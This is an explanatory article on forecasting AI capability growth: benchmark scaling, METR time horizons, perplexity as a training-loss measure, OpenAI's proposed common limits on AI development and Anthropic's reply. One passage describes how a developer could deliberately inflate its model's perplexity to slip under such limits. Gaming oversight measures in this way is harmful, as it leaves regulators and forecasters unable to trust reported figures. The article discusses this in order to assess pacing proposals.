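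The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of test. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98, so progress was almost the same on both tests. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.98. MMLU-Pro also changes the questions and the reasoning they require, so no single conversion between the two tests is correct.

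Forecasters can't avoid such conversions, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A ten-year forecast will probably depend on several generations of tests.

The ECI puts old and new tests on one scale, but its scores for the most capable models are imprecise. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, at 156.2 and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. That 6.3-point gap equals more than five months of progress at 14 points a year, yet the uncertainty ranges still overlap slightly. A few months of scores are therefore not enough to show that progress has slowed or sped up.

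### Tasks too long to measure

METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours because its current tasks are too short, and the uncertainty is large even below that limit. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

At that pace, the longest 50% horizon passed 16 hours around April 2026 and will reach a working month about 13 months later. METR therefore could not use its present tasks to confirm whether Whitfill and colleagues' forecast for a one-month horizon had come true. The 80% horizon remains measurable for longer, since it was three hours in April and would reach 16 hours in early 2027.

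METR could add longer tasks, but timing skilled people on month-long projects is slow and expensive. The horizon measure also scores each task only as pass or fail, with no standard limit on how much computation a model may use, which matters more as models work for longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe model capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

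### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity needs no tasks at all. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. If *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the loss in the scaling law *L* = *a C*^−α, so perplexity directly tests whether more compute still improves prediction.

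Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

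In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five to six months at the recent pace, or in about three to four years at the older one.

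Larger training runs can't explain much of this fall. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. Fitting the simple scaling law to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, with the estimates of their compute used earlier, gives an α of about 0.0153. Reaching 0.76 by compute alone would then take

$$\left(\frac{0.876}{0.76}\right)^{1/0.0153} \approx 10{,}000$$

times GPT-4.5's training compute. Rounding in GPT-4's loss alone allows anything from about 3,000 to 50,000, but GPT-6 Astra's run was probably only about three times as large as GPT-4.5's. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, unless something is wrong with the measurements.

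The perplexity measurements may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of newer models training on more code, which might make them better at predicting code without making them better at predicting everything. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open models on code, web pages and other text and found that the three perplexities correlated strongly. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

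Pachocki also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called more generally for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. According to the Rupture Brief, the essay does not name an outside verifier.

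### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the company's own loss curve since the first Claude. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how capable a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by choosing different training and test formats, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

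The evidence for the first objection is strong. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

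Losses also can't be compared directly between companies, because each company tests on its own code. Even on the same text, the average loss per token depends on how a model splits the text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 and another splits it into 300 with an average loss of 0.75, both have a total loss of 225 and predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove this difference.

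A developer could also deliberately make its model's perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens. Developers have little reason to do this while perplexity is only a research measure. If rules limited how low perplexity could go, they would have a reason, and forecasters could trust the published figures less.

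Perplexity rewards justified confidence as well as correct answers, a weakness that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses mathematically. Suppose one model always gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.6, so it always picks the right answer. Its average loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right option 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.24.

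### If prediction improves and capability does not

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss barely changed, so a forecast based on loss would have predicted these gains later than they happened. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes most of the progress to post-training and reasoning.

In 2026 there is weak evidence of the opposite problem, that better prediction now brings less capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year should add about 56 points a year, but the best score on the public ECI rose by only about 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026. The evidence is weak because the two indices have slightly different scales and the rate comes from a single pair of models. Tests that are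 too easy for the best models would also produce the same pattern. Loss and capability are still linked to some degree. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has both a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

If loss kept falling on trend but capability stopped improving in response, the scaling law would still be correct, but forecasts of AGI from compute would be too early. Capability could still improve in other ways. Ivanov modelled the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models from their perplexity and release date, and found a gain of 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity. That is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained at the open-weight frontier. If only those gains remained, a 30-point rise would take 4.3 years instead of 2.3. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models, and post-training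 gains might also shrink if pre-training stopped helping.

The failure would be harder to detect if it affected only open-ended work. Models could keep improving on mathematics and programming tests, and the ECI would keep rising, even if the models got no better at running a project. Experiments in real workplaces would be the best check, but only four of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit come from field experiments.

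### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders would need several kinds of data for each major model.

| Data | What forecasters could test |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final run, for experiments and for any teacher model | Whether compute is growing as projected |
| Loss per byte on a shared text that nobody trains on | Whether more compute still improves prediction |
| Scores with a stated limit on computation per task | Whether better prediction still brings more capability |
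| Results of new methods at the previous year's training budget | How much algorithms improve without more compute |
| Results for the same models on old and new versions of a test | Whether a change in the trend comes from the test |

Companies would also have to agree on what to count. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a standard definition of the uses of compute that improve AI capabilities. The definition is intended for limiting AI development, but it would help forecasters too, since two companies could otherwise report the same work differently.

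Some of this information already exists inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. In it, Anthropic also promises outside evaluators access to its internal data, but they may not be able to publish what they see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment of the company, saying it could help other developers move faster.

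Companies could reduce that risk by publishing less precise figures after a delay. Even a range spanning a factor of three, released a year late, would be useful. At 5× growth a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, which is much less than the uncertainty in many present estimates.
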